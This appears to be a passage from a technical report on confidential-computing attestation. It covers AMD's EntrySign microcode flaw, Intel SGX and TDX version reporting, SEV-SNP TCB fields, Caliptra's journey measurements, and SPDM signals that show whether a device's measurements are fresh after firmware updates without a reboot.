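The damage extends beyond confidential computing. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-36347*, which covers the same weakness on ordinary systems, warns that malicious microcode undermines the integrity of instruction execution in general. Google's researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections*, say it could also compromise Dynamic Root of Trust Measurement, which lets a running machine begin a new chain of measurements without restarting. That feature would otherwise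 be a natural way to get a recent measurement.

Google and AMD disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, shortly after Asus mentioned the fix in the release notes for a motherboard update. AMD's bulletin rates its severity 7.2 out of 10 and covers the first five EPYC generations.

| Processor series | Firmware package with the fix | Minimum microcode | Minimum SEV-SNP version in the report | Hot-loading later microcode |
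|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7001 (Naples) | NaplesPI 1.0.0.P, 13 December 2024 | 0x08001278 | None listed | Impossible after the update |
| EPYC 7002 (Rome) | RomePI 1.0.0.L, 13 December 2024 | 0x0830107D | None listed | Impossible after the update |
| EPYC 7003 (Milan) | MilanPI 1.0.0.F, 13 December 2024 | 0x0A0011DB | 0x18 | Requires this package or later |
| EPYC 9004 (Genoa) | GenoaPI 1.0.0.E, 16 December 2024 | 0x0A101154 | 0x17 | Requires this package or later |
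| EPYC 9005 (Turin) | TurinPI 1.0.0.5, planned for April 2025 | 0x0B002147 | None listed | Requires TurinPI 1.0.0.4 or later |

Some variants, such as Milan-X and Genoa-X, have their own microcode minimums. Naples and Rome predate SEV-SNP and its versioned key, so customers on those machines cannot confirm the fix through a version-bound signature.

On Milan and Genoa, AMD tells customers to check the version number of the SEV-SNP firmware, although the flaw was in microcode loading. The bulletin does not explain why, but one likely reason is that malicious microcode might report a false version number, while the PSP's firmware runs on a separate processor that the microcode does not control.

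### Why the fix needed a restart

If AMD had delivered the fix only as a patch for running machines, an attacker with administrator rights could have loaded malicious microcode first, and the fix would then have arrived on a processor the attacker already controlled. The new check therefore has to be in place before any software on the main cores can try to load a patch.

AMD therefore replaced the weak function with a secure hash and updated the PSP's firmware to install the new check before the main cores can load microcode. The PSP can do this because it starts first. Its firmware comes with the BIOS, so the operator has to install a new BIOS and restart the server. The restart also clears any malicious patch from the processor's memory.

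Since the change, an AMD processor with an old BIOS cannot verify the new signatures, and it raises a fault if the operating system tries to load a newer patch. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), an older Linux kernel may then leave the machine on the outdated microcode in its BIOS. Updated kernels detect the old BIOS and load the last compatible patch, from an October 2025 release. These machines keep their earlier protections but miss any microcode fix that AMD issues afterwards.

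On a machine with the new BIOS, the operating system can load microcode again. In Ubuntu's example, the BIOS of a Milan server loaded version 0x0A0011DB, the minimum in AMD's bulletin, and the operating system replaced it with 0x0A0011DE about two seconds into its start. Ubuntu calls this hot-loading too, even though it happens well before the machine does any work. From then on, a record of the BIOS version alone would have given the wrong microcode version for this server.

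In August 2025, after EntrySign, AMD (2025) disclosed CVE-2025-0032, a fault in how the processor cleans up while loading patches. This flaw could also let an administrator load malicious microcode. A verifier's minimum version needs to rise with each such discovery.

### Checking from outside the machine

AMD advised that a protected virtual machine could confirm the fix through its attestation report. In the oss-security discussion, Bachmeyer (2025) questioned how that could work, since an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the microcode can influence every instruction the virtual machine executes. If the virtual machine checks its own report, malicious microcode could make the check appear to succeed.

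In reply, pointard (2025) noted that the processor signs the report so that someone elsewhere can verify it. The signing key depends on the microcode version, so a machine with old microcode should not be able to produce a signature that appears to come from a newer version.

The reply works for the company in the earlier example, whose key server releases the key to a confidential AI model. The server runs on a computer that the attacker's microcode cannot affect, and it compares the version in the report with its own minimum. Malicious microcode could delay or block the report, but changing the version number would break the signature, so a machine without the fix would fail the check and not receive the key. A virtual machine that checked its own report and then unlocked its own data would not have this protection.

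Bachmeyer accepted that remote verification solves the problem for the virtual machine's owner, but asked whether current AMD processors can do any calculation that tampered microcode cannot interfere with. Some instructions on the much older K8 processor had that property. Bachmeyer also feared that a key tied to the microcode version must be stored in the microcode, where someone who decrypted a patch could find it. That fear seems unfounded, because the PSP derives the key from a secret in the chip and the microcode supplies only a version number.

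Exposure of the secret itself is a bigger worry. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from Milan processors using only software, which lets an attacker forge valid reports for any version. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first stage of their work as a legacy attack that its firmware has blocked since 2021. This should reassure an operator who keeps a server's firmware up to date and controls who can change it, but it is less reassuring to a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator decides which firmware to install. Such a customer could set the verifier to refuse all Milan chips, since AMD's certificates identify the processor family.

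### Intel's snapshot

Intel's SGX attestation also reports a security version for microcode, called CPUSVN. Zhang (2022), an Intel engineer, calls this value "only a snapshot" in *Support microcode updates affecting SGX*, a proposal to Linux developers. When Linux first uses SGX after a restart, the hardware records the microcode versions of all the system's processors and locks the result until the next restart.

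Suppose a server starts at 09:00 with old microcode, and at 11:00 an administrator loads a patch that closes a serious hole. At noon, an enclave (a protected part of a program in SGX) requests a decryption key. Its report still lists the 09:00 version, so a key server that requires the patch will refuse the request, even though the patch is running. This server is safer than its report suggests, the opposite of the accelerator in the earlier example. The operator has to restart the server, but the error does not expose the key.

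Intel had a good reason not to raise the number when the patch loads. An attacker may have used the vulnerability before 11:00 to take over an enclave or steal its keys, and patching the processor does not undo that. If the compromised enclave could report the new version at noon, the key server would trust it. Intel therefore assumes that a microcode update affecting SGX leaves every running enclave and every internal SGX key compromised. AMD handles the same problem by including the version at the virtual machine's launch as a separate value in the report.

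### Raising Intel's number without a restart

Operators dislike restarting servers, and Zhang notes that microcode patches now come more often and matter more for security. Intel added the EUPDATESVN instruction, which updates CPUSVN on a running machine. After the administrator loads the new microcode, Linux runs EUPDATESVN so that enclaves can report it.

The instruction succeeds only if all SGX memory is marked as unused, so no enclave from before the update can remain. The processor also generates new internal keys. Enclaves that start afterwards can report the new version, and none of them has run on the old microcode.

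Zhang's proposal would have let an administrator trigger the change at a convenient time. Linux would then have blocked new enclaves and destroyed the existing ones, which could have taken seconds or minutes on a machine with gigabytes of SGX memory. Zhang accepted this disruption because programmers are supposed to design enclaves that cope with termination at any moment.

Linux eventually adopted a less disruptive version. With the code contributed in Reshetova's *x86/sgx* (2025), Linux tries EUPDATESVN whenever a program opens SGX and no other program has it open, when there are no enclaves to destroy. Usually the version is already current and nothing visible changes. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'x86_sgx_for_6.19-rc1'* records that the feature arrived in version 6.19 and states that operators previously had to restart a machine before its enclaves could attest to new microcode.

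With the automatic method, Linux counts the programs and virtual machines that have SGX open and runs the instruction only when the count is zero. If the operator of a busy server replaces enclaves one at a time to keep the service running, the count may never reach zero, and the reports will keep showing the old version. To update the version without a restart, the operator has to close all the enclaves at the same time, if only briefly.

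Some older processors lack the instruction. Reshetova's code skips the step on such machines without an error message, so an administrator who loads a patch there may assume that attestation now reflects the patch. The verifier will still receive the version from the first use of SGX after the last restart.

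## How does attestation record firmware updated without a reboot?

Intel's EUPDATESVN instruction lets a running machine attest to new microcode, but only when no SGX enclave is open. A similar rule would be difficult for operators who rent out whole virtual machines, because one server may run confidential virtual machines, or guests, for many customers. To restart the server, the operator has to shut the guests down or move them to other servers. Some operators will put off a security fix to avoid this, leaving their servers running firmware with a known flaw.

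A hitless update replaces firmware while the device keeps working. Cloud providers want to update AMD's SEV firmware this way so that security fixes don't disrupt their customers, according to *Supporting SEV firmware hotload in KVM* (2025), a KVM Forum talk on Linux's built-in hypervisor. In *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, a request to merge new code into Linux, Hansen (2026) reports that users of Intel's TDX want the same.

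Firmware updated without a reboot inherits memory, settings and guests from the old version. CHIPS Alliance (2025) warns in version 2.0 of the Caliptra specification that a flaw in the old version can therefore still affect a device after the update. A verifier thus has reason to check what ran earlier as well as what is running now. TDX, SEV-SNP and Caliptra differ in how much of that history they record.

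### Replacing Intel's TDX module

The TDX module is software that sits between the hypervisor and the protected guests and keeps the host from accessing a guest's memory and processor state. The BIOS loads it at boot, and for years Linux could not replace it without a reboot. The BIOS also loads a small program, P-SEAMLDR, into the same protected range of memory, and P-SEAMLDR can install another TDX module later.

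Gao (2026), in *Runtime TDX module update support*, describes Linux code that uses P-SEAMLDR to update the module under running guests. The update goes as follows:

1. An administrator's tool picks a suitable module and passes it to the kernel.
2. The kernel stops ordinary work on every processor core, which pauses all the guests. Linux has no gentler way to hold back calls to the module during the change.
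3. The kernel tells the old module to shut down and hand over its records of the guests.
4. The cores call P-SEAMLDR one at a time to install the new module, because the hardware lets only one core use the loader at once.
5. The kernel initialises the new module on each core.
6. The new module takes over the old module's records. Gao explains in a note on this step that the kernel could repeat the setup it performed at boot, but that would not leave the module in quite the right state.
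7. The kernel reads the new version number, and the guests resume.

If the update fails after the old module has shut down, every TDX guest on the server terminates, and the operator must restart the server before it can run TDX guests again. An administrator who picks an incompatible module can therefore cause the outage that the update was meant to avoid.

Intel numbers its modules in the form x.y.z, and a hitless update can change only z. Even then, the new module may be incompatible with the old one. The Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/virt, branch v7.2-rc7* (2026), a log of changes, gives the example of a module at 1.5.6 that might accept 1.5.7 but not 1.5.50. Intel publishes a file listing the oldest module each update can start from, and its tool checks that file. Linux leaves the choice of version to this tool, including whether to upgrade or downgrade. P-SEAMLDR also accepts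 a limited number of updates, and Linux shows the administrator how many remain.

Gao posted the tenth version of the code on 20 May 2026 and hoped to see it in Linux 7.2. Hansen submitted it for merging on 15 June, and Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, merged it the next day. The log for the seventh release candidate of 7.2 includes the merge.

Many existing servers may not benefit from updates without a reboot. On processors with a certain fault, a call to P-SEAMLDR clears a data structure that the hypervisor needs to run its guests, so Linux does not offer the updates on those processors. The Linux kernel's note on the fault describes it as a property of TDX-capable processors that will be fixed in future ones. Operators should check whether their processors have the fault before planning to rely on hitless updates.

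### Launch-time and current versions

TDX attestation distinguishes the module version at a guest's launch from the current version. Suppose a guest starts under module 1.5.6 and the operator updates the server to 1.5.7. The launch-time value continues to stand for 1.5.6, and the current value moves to 1.5.7. (The report uses security version numbers, which may stay the same between two releases, but the principle is the same.)

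A firmware update cannot undo a theft that happened under the old version, as with SGX enclaves and microcode. A cautious verifier will therefore require the launch-time version to meet its minimum too, and if that version falls short, the customer will have to start a new guest. The current version matters for any secret that the guest has yet to receive.

Gao mentions a hypothetical customer who wants to audit every update and stop trusting the host until the audit is finished. The current version partly allows this, because the customer's key server can withhold new keys from guests on an unaudited module. But that version does not protect secrets already in the guest's memory, because the new module controls that memory as soon as the guest resumes. The customer learns of the change only by requesting another report.

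The report's two values can show which firmware version a guest started under and which it runs under now, but not any versions in between. A guest that started under 1.5.6 and was updated to 1.5.7 and then 1.5.8 would have the same two values as one updated directly from 1.5.6 to 1.5.8.

### Updating while the host builds a guest

An update while a guest is being built can also corrupt the measurement of the guest itself. The TDX module computes this measurement over many separate calls. The host adds pages of memory to the guest, the module adds their contents to a running hash, and the host finally declares the guest complete. The module has to store the unfinished hash between calls.

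A new module may store unfinished hashes in a different format. If the update happens partway through a hash, the new module will misread the stored value and continue from it, so the final measurement will match no reference value. The verifier will then reject the guest even though nobody has tampered with it. Updating the module while a guest is moving between servers carries a similar risk, because the module then holds unfinished encryption work.

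This failure is inconvenient rather than dangerous, since the customer loses a guest that has not yet received any secrets. It is hard to diagnose because a wrong measurement does not show whether an attacker or an update caused it.

The sixth version of the code, which Gao posted in March 2026, avoids the problem by refusing the update while the host is building or moving a guest. When the kernel tells the old module to shut down, it sets a flag that makes the module refuse in that case. The administrator's tool then receives a "device-busy" error and can try again. The kernel sets the flag only if the module advertises support for it, so older modules don't have this protection.

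The tenth version has a patch for the same purpose, "Reject updates during compatibility-sensitive operations". Hansen's list of merged patches has none by that name. The check may have been merged as part of another patch, but an operator should confirm that before updating a server on which customers are starting guests.

### AMD's trial period for new firmware

AMD's PSP, which runs the SEV-SNP firmware, can load a new version provisionally, which gives the host a chance to test it and go back. Andersen (2026), in *crypto/ccp*, a proposed change to Linux, sets out the steps:

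1. The kernel checks for guests that use the older forms of SEV, which predate SEV-SNP. If any are running, it refuses to update. If that part of the firmware is merely switched on, the kernel shuts it down for the update and starts it again afterwards.
2. The kernel gives the new firmware to the PSP, which checks AMD's signature and the version number.
3. The PSP switches to the new firmware, and SEV-SNP guests carry on under it.
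4. If the administrator is satisfied, a separate command commits the update. After that, the PSP will not accept anything older.
5. If not, the administrator loads the old firmware in the same way as the new.

Rolling back to the committed firmware is safe for the guests. The PSP keeps a record of each guest in main memory, and new firmware may convert that record to a new format. AMD promises in its specification, which Andersen quotes, that the committed firmware can always convert it back.

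When an update fails, the PSP sometimes returns to the old firmware on its own and work continues. In other cases it accepts only another firmware load, and the administrator has to supply the old image because Linux doesn't keep a copy. In the worst case, the PSP behaves unpredictably and AMD recommends restarting the machine. Updates that cross version 1.58.03 appear to time out even though they succeed, so Andersen's code checks whether the PSP still responds.

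Andersen posted the code on 30 April 2026 as a first request for comments, an early version shared for criticism. It takes over from another developer's attempt, posted in November 2024. Operators should therefore check that their kernel supports live updates, regardless of what AMD's firmware supports. Linux already loads newer SEV firmware at boot, before any guests are running.

### Four versions in one report

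An SEV-SNP attestation report has four fields for the TCB version, the combined value that covers the SEV-SNP firmware, the microcode and other components.

| Field | What it records | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The versions running now | At every load, including a provisional one |
| Committed | The oldest versions to which the host may return | When the host commits an update |
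| Launch | The current version when the guest started on this machine | Never, while the guest stays there |
| Reported | The version for which the PSP signs | When the host sets it or commits an update |

Suppose a guest starts on a machine whose SEV-SNP firmware has security version 23, and the host then loads version 24.

| Event | Current | Committed | Launch | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
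| Guest starts | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Host loads version 24 provisionally | 24 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Host commits version 24 | 24 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Host returns to version 23 instead of committing | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

The last row is identical to the first. If an attacker exploited a flaw in version 24 during the trial, a report requested afterwards would not show that version 24 had ever run.

Although the system is meant to protect customers from the host, the host can set the reported firmware version. It cannot overstate the version, because a chip cannot compute the VCEK, its signing key, for firmware newer than its own. Reporting an older version lets the operator keep using existing certificates for a while after an update.

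A verifier should check the reported version against its minimum first, because that is the only one of the four version fields that the signing key depends on. An attacker who had stolen the key for version 23 could forge a report with 24 in the current field, but could not produce a valid signature for a report with 24 in the reported field. Once the reported version passes, the launch version gives the same kind of warning as in TDX.

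### A server that reported 23 while running 24

These fields can confuse honest operators as well. Red Hat's bug report *The TCB versions did NOT match on Milan* describes a server with a third-generation EPYC processor. A checking tool found that the platform's SEV-SNP firmware was at version 24 but its reported version was 23. Every other check passed. The server's log shows that Linux had updated the firmware from 1.55.17 to 1.55.29 less than four seconds into boot.

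The bug report does not give a cause. The numbers fit the second row of the table above, where the host has loaded new firmware but not yet committed it. However, someone could also have set the reported version by hand.

The difference of one matters because AMD set 24 (0x18 in hexadecimal) as the minimum for this processor series after EntrySign. A customer who followed AMD's advice would have refused to send secrets to this server, even though it was running the required SEV-SNP firmware. The operator could have fixed the mismatch without a restart.

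Refusing would also have been right because the server's microcode was outdated. The log lists it as 0x0A0011D5, which is older than the 0x0A0011DB that AMD's bulletin requires. If the operator had just raised the reported SEV-SNP version to 24, a verifier that checked only that number would have accepted the server. Hitless updates make such mixtures more likely because they let operators replace one component without changing the others. A verifier should therefore set a minimum version for each component.

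### What a hitless update replaces in Caliptra

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust for datacenter chips, has three layers of code. The ROM never changes. It starts a small first stage, which starts the runtime firmware. The runtime firmware handles attestation requests from the rest of the chip.

A hitless update can replace only the runtime firmware. According to the CHIPS Alliance, the ROM will not start an update that changes the first stage, the owner's public key or which of the manufacturer's keys are used to check signatures. Changing any of these requires a cold boot, meaning a start from power-off. For a hitless update to last, the operator also has to write the new runtime firmware to permanent storage, or the old version will return at the next restart.

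Caliptra resets itself during the update while the chip's other processors keep running. The ROM checks that both the manufacturer and the owner have signed the new image, then restarts the first stage. The first stage measures the new runtime firmware, combines the hash with its own secret to derive a new secret and signing key, and issues a certificate for that key.

Most DICE devices cannot repeat this derivation after start-up. Caliptra can, because it keeps the first stage's secret so that the first stage can use it again after the reset. The chip's original device secret stays inaccessible until the next cold boot. The runtime firmware has no access to the first stage's secret, so a flawed version has its own secret but cannot calculate the one its replacement will get.

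### Versions A, B and A again

Caliptra records each load of runtime firmware in two registers. The current register holds the measurement of the version now running, and the first stage starts it afresh at every update. The journey register is never cleared until the next cold boot, so each new measurement goes on top of the earlier ones:

`current = H(0 || measurement)`

`journey = H(previous journey || measurement)`

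Suppose a device boots with firmware version A (measurement a), updates to version B (measurement b), and then returns to A because B has a serious flaw.

| Event | Current register | Journey register |
|---|---|---|
| Cold boot with A | H(0 \|\| a) | J1 = H(0 \|\| a) |
| Hitless update to B | H(0 \|\| b) | J2 = H(J1 \|\| b) |
| Hitless update back to A | H(0 \|\| a) | J3 = H(J2 \|\| a) |

A device that has run only A since its cold boot has H(0 || a) in both registers. The device that returned to A has the same current value and the same runtime signing key, because Caliptra derives that key only from current measurements. But its journey value is J3, which cannot return to H(0 || a) without another cold boot.

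Caliptra would block this return to A if the manufacturer had given A a security version number below the minimum stored in the chip's fuses. Changes to fuses are permanent, so under the specification manufacturers are expected to raise that minimum sparingly. Many returns to an older version will therefore be possible.

The verifier normally needs a log of the updates to turn J3 back into a list of versions. Like a TPM's log, it doesn't have to be protected, but someone has to keep it. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0*, Caliptra's internal log does not survive an update, so the operator is supposed to save a copy beforehand. Without the log, a verifier could still hash each possible sequence of versions and compare the result with J3. With three known versions and at most five loads, there are only 363 sequences to try.

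The verifier should first use the certificate from the first stage to confirm that a trustworthy version is running now, because the runtime firmware reads the journey register and passes the value on, and a malicious version could report a false value. If A is running, the verifier can trust the value A reports, and B could not have altered the register while B was running. However, B could have altered the measurements of other components, which Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory, so a verifier that finds B in the log should stop relying on those measurements.

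### Keys that depend on the journey

Caliptra's runtime firmware also uses the journey register as one of several inputs when it derives the keys that sign for the rest of the chip, and it puts the journey value in their certificates. The returned device in the example would therefore not sign with the same key as a device that had only run A. Caliptra lets the chip use each key only while the measurements in its certificate match the recorded state, so a signature over a new random number shows that the recorded measurements are up to date.

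This can make stored secrets inaccessible. A chip may have an external TPM lock a secret so that only a particular Caliptra key can unlock it. Suppose the chip updates its processor's microcode from A to B to C without a restart. After the next cold boot, it starts directly with C. This different sequence produces a different key, so the TPM will not unlock the secret.

According to the specification, the chip can prepare before the restart by having Caliptra calculate the key that a direct start with C would produce, then locking the secret to that key instead. The calculation works only for the Caliptra firmware running at the time, so if the operator intends to start with newer Caliptra firmware, the chip has to update to it first.

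### Changes elsewhere on the chip

The surrounding chip has many components with firmware of their own, and any of them may restart or update independently. Caliptra keeps a journey measurement and a reboot counter for each. The counter is there because the verifier is assumed to have a log of updates but not of partial resets, and each partial reset adds the same measurement to the journey again. The CHIPS Alliance gives this example:

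| Event | Counter | Entry in the update log | Measurements in the journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold boot with A | 0 | 0, A | A |
| One partial reset | 1 | None | A, A |
| Hitless update to B | 2 | 2, B | A, A, B |
| Two partial resets | 4 | None | A, A, B, B, B |

The verifier can work out from two log entries and a final count of 4 that the component loaded A twice and B three times. It then recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed journey value. Version 2.1 of the specification, also from the CHIPS Alliance, keeps these rules.

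Here too, Caliptra depends on the surrounding chip to report changes. If a component loads new firmware and the chip does not report it, neither the counter nor the journey measurement changes.

Caliptra 2.x reduces this dependence in subsystem mode, where Caliptra also controls part of the boot process. Chips that use this mode have a second small processor, the manufacturer control unit, which loads firmware for the other components. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, the control unit cannot replace its own firmware unaided. It sends Caliptra a request, and Caliptra resets it and copies in the new code. For the other components, the verifier still depends on the control unit's firmware to report changes. In the older passive mode, the chip loads everything except Caliptra's own firmware, and Caliptra depends on the chip entirely.

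### When Caliptra stops attesting

A reset in the middle of an operation may leave Caliptra's stored measurements half-written. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* and *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.1* both require the firmware to disable attestation if it detects this. Version 1.0 also has new firmware check the stored measurements after every hitless update, and disable attestation if they are inconsistent or do not match the journey register.

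According to version 1.0, Caliptra disables attestation by overwriting its current secret with zeros and deriving a new signing key from them. It can still produce reports, which may help an engineer find the fault, but the certificates no longer lead back to the manufacturer, so every verifier should reject them. Only a cold reset restores attestation.

This is a sensible choice for security, since a missing report does less harm than a wrong one. But a badly timed reset during a hitless update can still force the operator to restart the chip. Until the restart, the chip may keep working normally, but a key server that requires a valid report will not send it any keys.

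### One report, requested after the update

Many verifiers request only one report, when a guest or job starts. What the report shows depends on the design and on when the guest started. In the table, A, B and C are successive firmware versions with different version numbers, and the verifier requests a report only at the end.

| Design | Server went A, B, A, with a guest from the first A | Server went A, B, C, with a guest from A | Server went A, B, C, with a new guest under C |
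|---|---|---|---|
| TDX | Launch A, current A | Launch A, current C | Launch C, current C |
| SEV-SNP | Launch A, current A | Launch A, current C | Launch C, current C |
| Caliptra | Current A, journey A, B, A | Current C, journey A, B, C | Current C, journey A, B, C |

The first column assumes that each device permits the return to A, which for SEV-SNP means the host never committed B. The Caliptra row covers Caliptra's own firmware, or a component whose changes the chip reports accurately.

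If B is an old version with a known flaw, a verifier can set minimum version numbers that require both the launch and current versions to be newer than B. A server that only moves to newer versions cannot then have run B during the guest's life. These minimums fail when B is newer than A but worse, for example because a routine update introduced a flaw that the manufacturer discovered a month later. A guest that started under A may have spent that month under B, and a TDX or SEV-SNP report requested after the move to C would not show it. To find out, the customer would need the operator's maintenance records or earlier reports from the same guest.

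The last column shows that a launch version describes a guest's history rather than the server's. A guest that starts under C reports C twice, whatever firmware the server ran that morning. This is usually harmless, but an attacker who used a flaw in B to steal a server-wide key could still have that key.

Caliptra's journey covers the whole period since the last cold boot, so the verifier can find B in any of the three cases. An operator can start a new journey by cold booting the device, which also clears whatever B left in memory. However, a cold boot does not undo the leak of any secrets by B, and the new journey will contain no record of B.

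These values change only when firmware arrives through the official update path. The attacker in the earlier example altered an accelerator's firmware in memory without using that path, so the launch version, the current version and the journey would all have stayed the same.

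## How can a verifier tell that a device's measurements are out of date?

The accelerator would reveal the 11:00 alteration only if it hashed its firmware again before signing the noon report. SPDM, the message standard that many server components use for attestation, lets a verifier ask whether a device can do this. It also gives devices several ways to signal that their code or settings have changed.

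In SPDM, the device is the responder and the other side is the requester. The requester may be the verifier itself, but it is often the host computer or the server's management controller, which passes the device's answers to a verifier elsewhere.

### One bit for fresh measurements

An SPDM exchange begins with the requester asking which versions of SPDM the device supports, what it can do and which cryptographic algorithms it can use. The reply about capabilities contains a bit named MEAS_FRESH_CAP. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), version 1.4 of the standard from the industry association that maintains it, defines the bit's values as follows:

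- 0: the device may return measurements that it computed at its last reset.
- 1: the device can recompute all its measurements without a reset, and always returns fresh ones.

If the bit is 0 and the requester needs fresh measurements, someone has to reset the device before the requester asks again. Resetting a busy accelerator interrupts its job. It also destroys the evidence of what was running before the reset, because the new hash describes only the restarted device.

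A verifier cannot detect out-of-date measurements by adding a random number to its request, because a device with the bit set to 0 can sign that number together with a three-week-old hash and still comply with the standard.

The bit covers the whole device, so a 0 doesn't mean every value is old. A device that rehashes its firmware on request but reads its hardware configuration only at boot has to leave the bit at 0.

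A 1 does not show which copy of the firmware the device hashed, because the definition covers only when the device computes the hash. Most devices keep one copy in permanent storage and run another from memory. A device that rehashed the stored copy would arguably satisfy the definition but would miss the alteration at 11:00. Customers should ask the manufacturer which copy the device hashes.

Product documentation can blur the same distinction. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation*, which covers AMD's Alveo MA35D card, lists the command for requesting measurements under "run-time attestation". The label may mean only that the host can send the request while the card is running.

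The device's signature covers the capabilities reply as well as the measurements. A dishonest host therefore cannot change the bit from 0 to 1 on its way to a remote verifier, as long as the verifier receives all the messages and checks the signature over them.

### Changes during a request, and updates still waiting

A device stores its measurements under numbered indices, and a requester can ask for them one at a time. Signing each reply would be slow, so DMTF suggests asking for most of them unsigned and requesting one signature at the end that covers the whole series. The device might change partway through, so the final reply has a field for this:

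| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 00 | The device does not detect such changes |
| 01 | At least one value already sent has changed |
| 10 | The device checked and found no change |

A careless verifier could misread 00 as meaning that nothing has changed. The field also covers only the current series of requests, which may last less than a second, so even a 10 doesn't show whether anything changed in the hours since boot.

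Another option lets the requester ask for the measurements that a pending update will produce, which is useful for approving the update in advance. If an accelerator is running flawed firmware while an approved version waits to take effect, a dishonest host could request the pending measurements and forward a genuine signature over the approved version's hash. The signature also covers the request, so the verifier can catch this by checking which option the host chose, but a verifier that reads only the measurements might miss it.

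### What happens when the device changes

A device may install new firmware without a reset after a requester has started an exchange. Once a change that affects its measurements has taken effect, the device must stop answering ordinary requests until the requester starts again by requesting the SPDM version. Until then, it may drop ordinary requests silently or reply with a RequestResynch error.

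This stops a requester from continuing as if nothing had changed, but it is a poor way to detect an update. The requester cannot tell a dropped request from a lost message, and the error does not identify what changed. A requester that restarts the exchange after the update for some other reason never sees the error. A remote verifier also depends on the host to pass the error on.

Different rules apply inside a secure session, an encrypted or authenticated channel between requester and device. The requester chooses a policy when it opens the session by key exchange:

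| Policy bit | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | The device ends the session when an update that affects its measurements takes effect | The device follows its own policy on whether to end the session |
| Events | The requester chooses any notifications it wants | The device subscribes the requester to every notification it supports |

DMTF gives the example of a device policy that ends the session only if an update changes the security version of the firmware that manages SPDM sessions. A requester cannot find a device's policy in the standard, so it needs the manufacturer's documentation.

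The requester can also ask for a signed hash of all the device's measurements when it opens the session. If the termination bit is 0, a session that is still open means that no declared update has changed those measurements since. A customer who sends data to an accelerator through such a session would be well protected against unnoticed updates, but every routine patch would end the session. If the bit is 1, the job may keep running through the patch, but the customer then needs some other way to learn about it.

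### Notice of a changed measurement

Events are notifications that a device sends during a secure session. A requester queries the device for the event types it supports, then subscribes to the ones it needs. Two event types concern measurements.

MeasurementChanged signals that one or more measurements have changed. It contains a 256-bit map in which each usable bit stands for one measurement index. The subscriber learns which measurements have changed but has to request the new values separately.

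MeasurementPreUpdate announces a change that has not yet taken effect. The subscriber can request the pending values and end the session if it finds them unacceptable, but it cannot stop the update. The device should wait to apply the update until each subscriber has acknowledged the notice, ended its session or taken too long to reply. The delay gives a customer time to stop sending data, but it does not remove a decryption key that the device already holds.

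Both event types are optional. The only event type that a device with event support must offer is EventLost, which reports that earlier notifications went missing. A verifier that relies on the general capability bit for events could wait for a notification of changed measurements that never comes, so it has to check the list of supported event types.

The termination policy also affects events, which travel inside the session. If an update ends the session, the device can no longer use it to send MeasurementChanged. A subscriber that wants this event after a firmware update probably has to set the termination bit to 1, and even then the device might not keep the session open. If the bit is 0, the end of the session serves as the notice.

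Some connections don't allow a device to send a message unprompted. The subscriber then has to poll for events and may learn of one up to a full polling interval late.

### A log that accumulates

Only subscribers connected at the time receive events. For a verifier that connects later, SPDM has an optional measurement extension log. The device adds entries to this log as it loads firmware, installs updates or changes settings. A running hash, which the device can sign, protects the log the way a TPM register protects a boot log. If the device adds an entry after signing the hash but before sending the log, the two will not match and the verifier must request the hash again.

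DMTF gives an example of a log with 11 entries and two running hashes:

| Entry | Contents | Included in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Label, "ROM" | Neither hash |
| 2 | Hash of the ROM code | Hash 1 |
| 3 | Hardware configuration | Hash 1 |
| 4 | Label, "Boot FW" | Neither hash |
| 5 | Security version of the boot firmware | Hash 2 |
| 6 | Version of the boot firmware | Hash 2 |
| 7 | Hash of the boot firmware | Hash 2 |
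| 8 | Label, "ROM patch" | Neither hash |
| 9 | Hash of the ROM patch | Hash 1 |
| 10 | Label, "Application FW" | Neither hash |
| 11 | Hash of the application firmware | Hash 2 |

The labels make the log readable, but neither running hash covers them. A host that relays the log outside a secure session could relabel the ROM patch without causing a mismatch, so a verifier should identify each piece of code by its hash.

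A device may clear the log at a reset or keep it, and if it keeps it, it may also record the resets. A log kept across resets would go further back than Caliptra's journey measurement, which restarts at every cold boot. However, manufacturers decide which events to record, and a device that logs only the boot sequence still complies with the standard. The entry format also has no field for the time, so a verifier can establish that an update came after boot, but not whether it came before or after a particular customer's job.

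### Which signals does a real network adapter offer?

NVIDIA's ConnectX adapters, which connect servers to a network, can attest separately from the server. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists eight SPDM commands and three capabilities. According to the list, the adapters can supply certificates, answer a challenge to prove their identity, and sign their measurements. The list does not include MEAS_FRESH_CAP, and neither does version 4.0 of the document, which NVIDIA (2025) last updated in December.

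The bit is 0 if the list names every capability the adapters have, but the list may be incomplete. It covers SPDM 1.1, whereas the measurement tables for the newer ConnectX-9 mention entries that the adapter no longer reports under SPDM 1.2 and later. An owner can check the bit by sending the adapter the capabilities request, one of the eight listed commands.

None of the eight commands opens a secure session, subscribes to events or fetches a log. An adapter that supported only these commands would give a verifier no advance notice of an update and no history beyond what its measurements contain.

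The ConnectX-9 measurements contain some evidence from boot. NVIDIA describes a DICE certificate chain in which the adapter generates the last two certificates as it starts. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the runtime firmware. The adapter signs the SPDM measurements with the last certificate's private key.

NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the same two hashes as entries 15 and 16 of the measurement list and specifies that they should match the certificates. If the adapter rehashed altered firmware in memory, entry 16 would no longer match. A match is weaker evidence, because an adapter that repeated its boot-time value would also produce a match.

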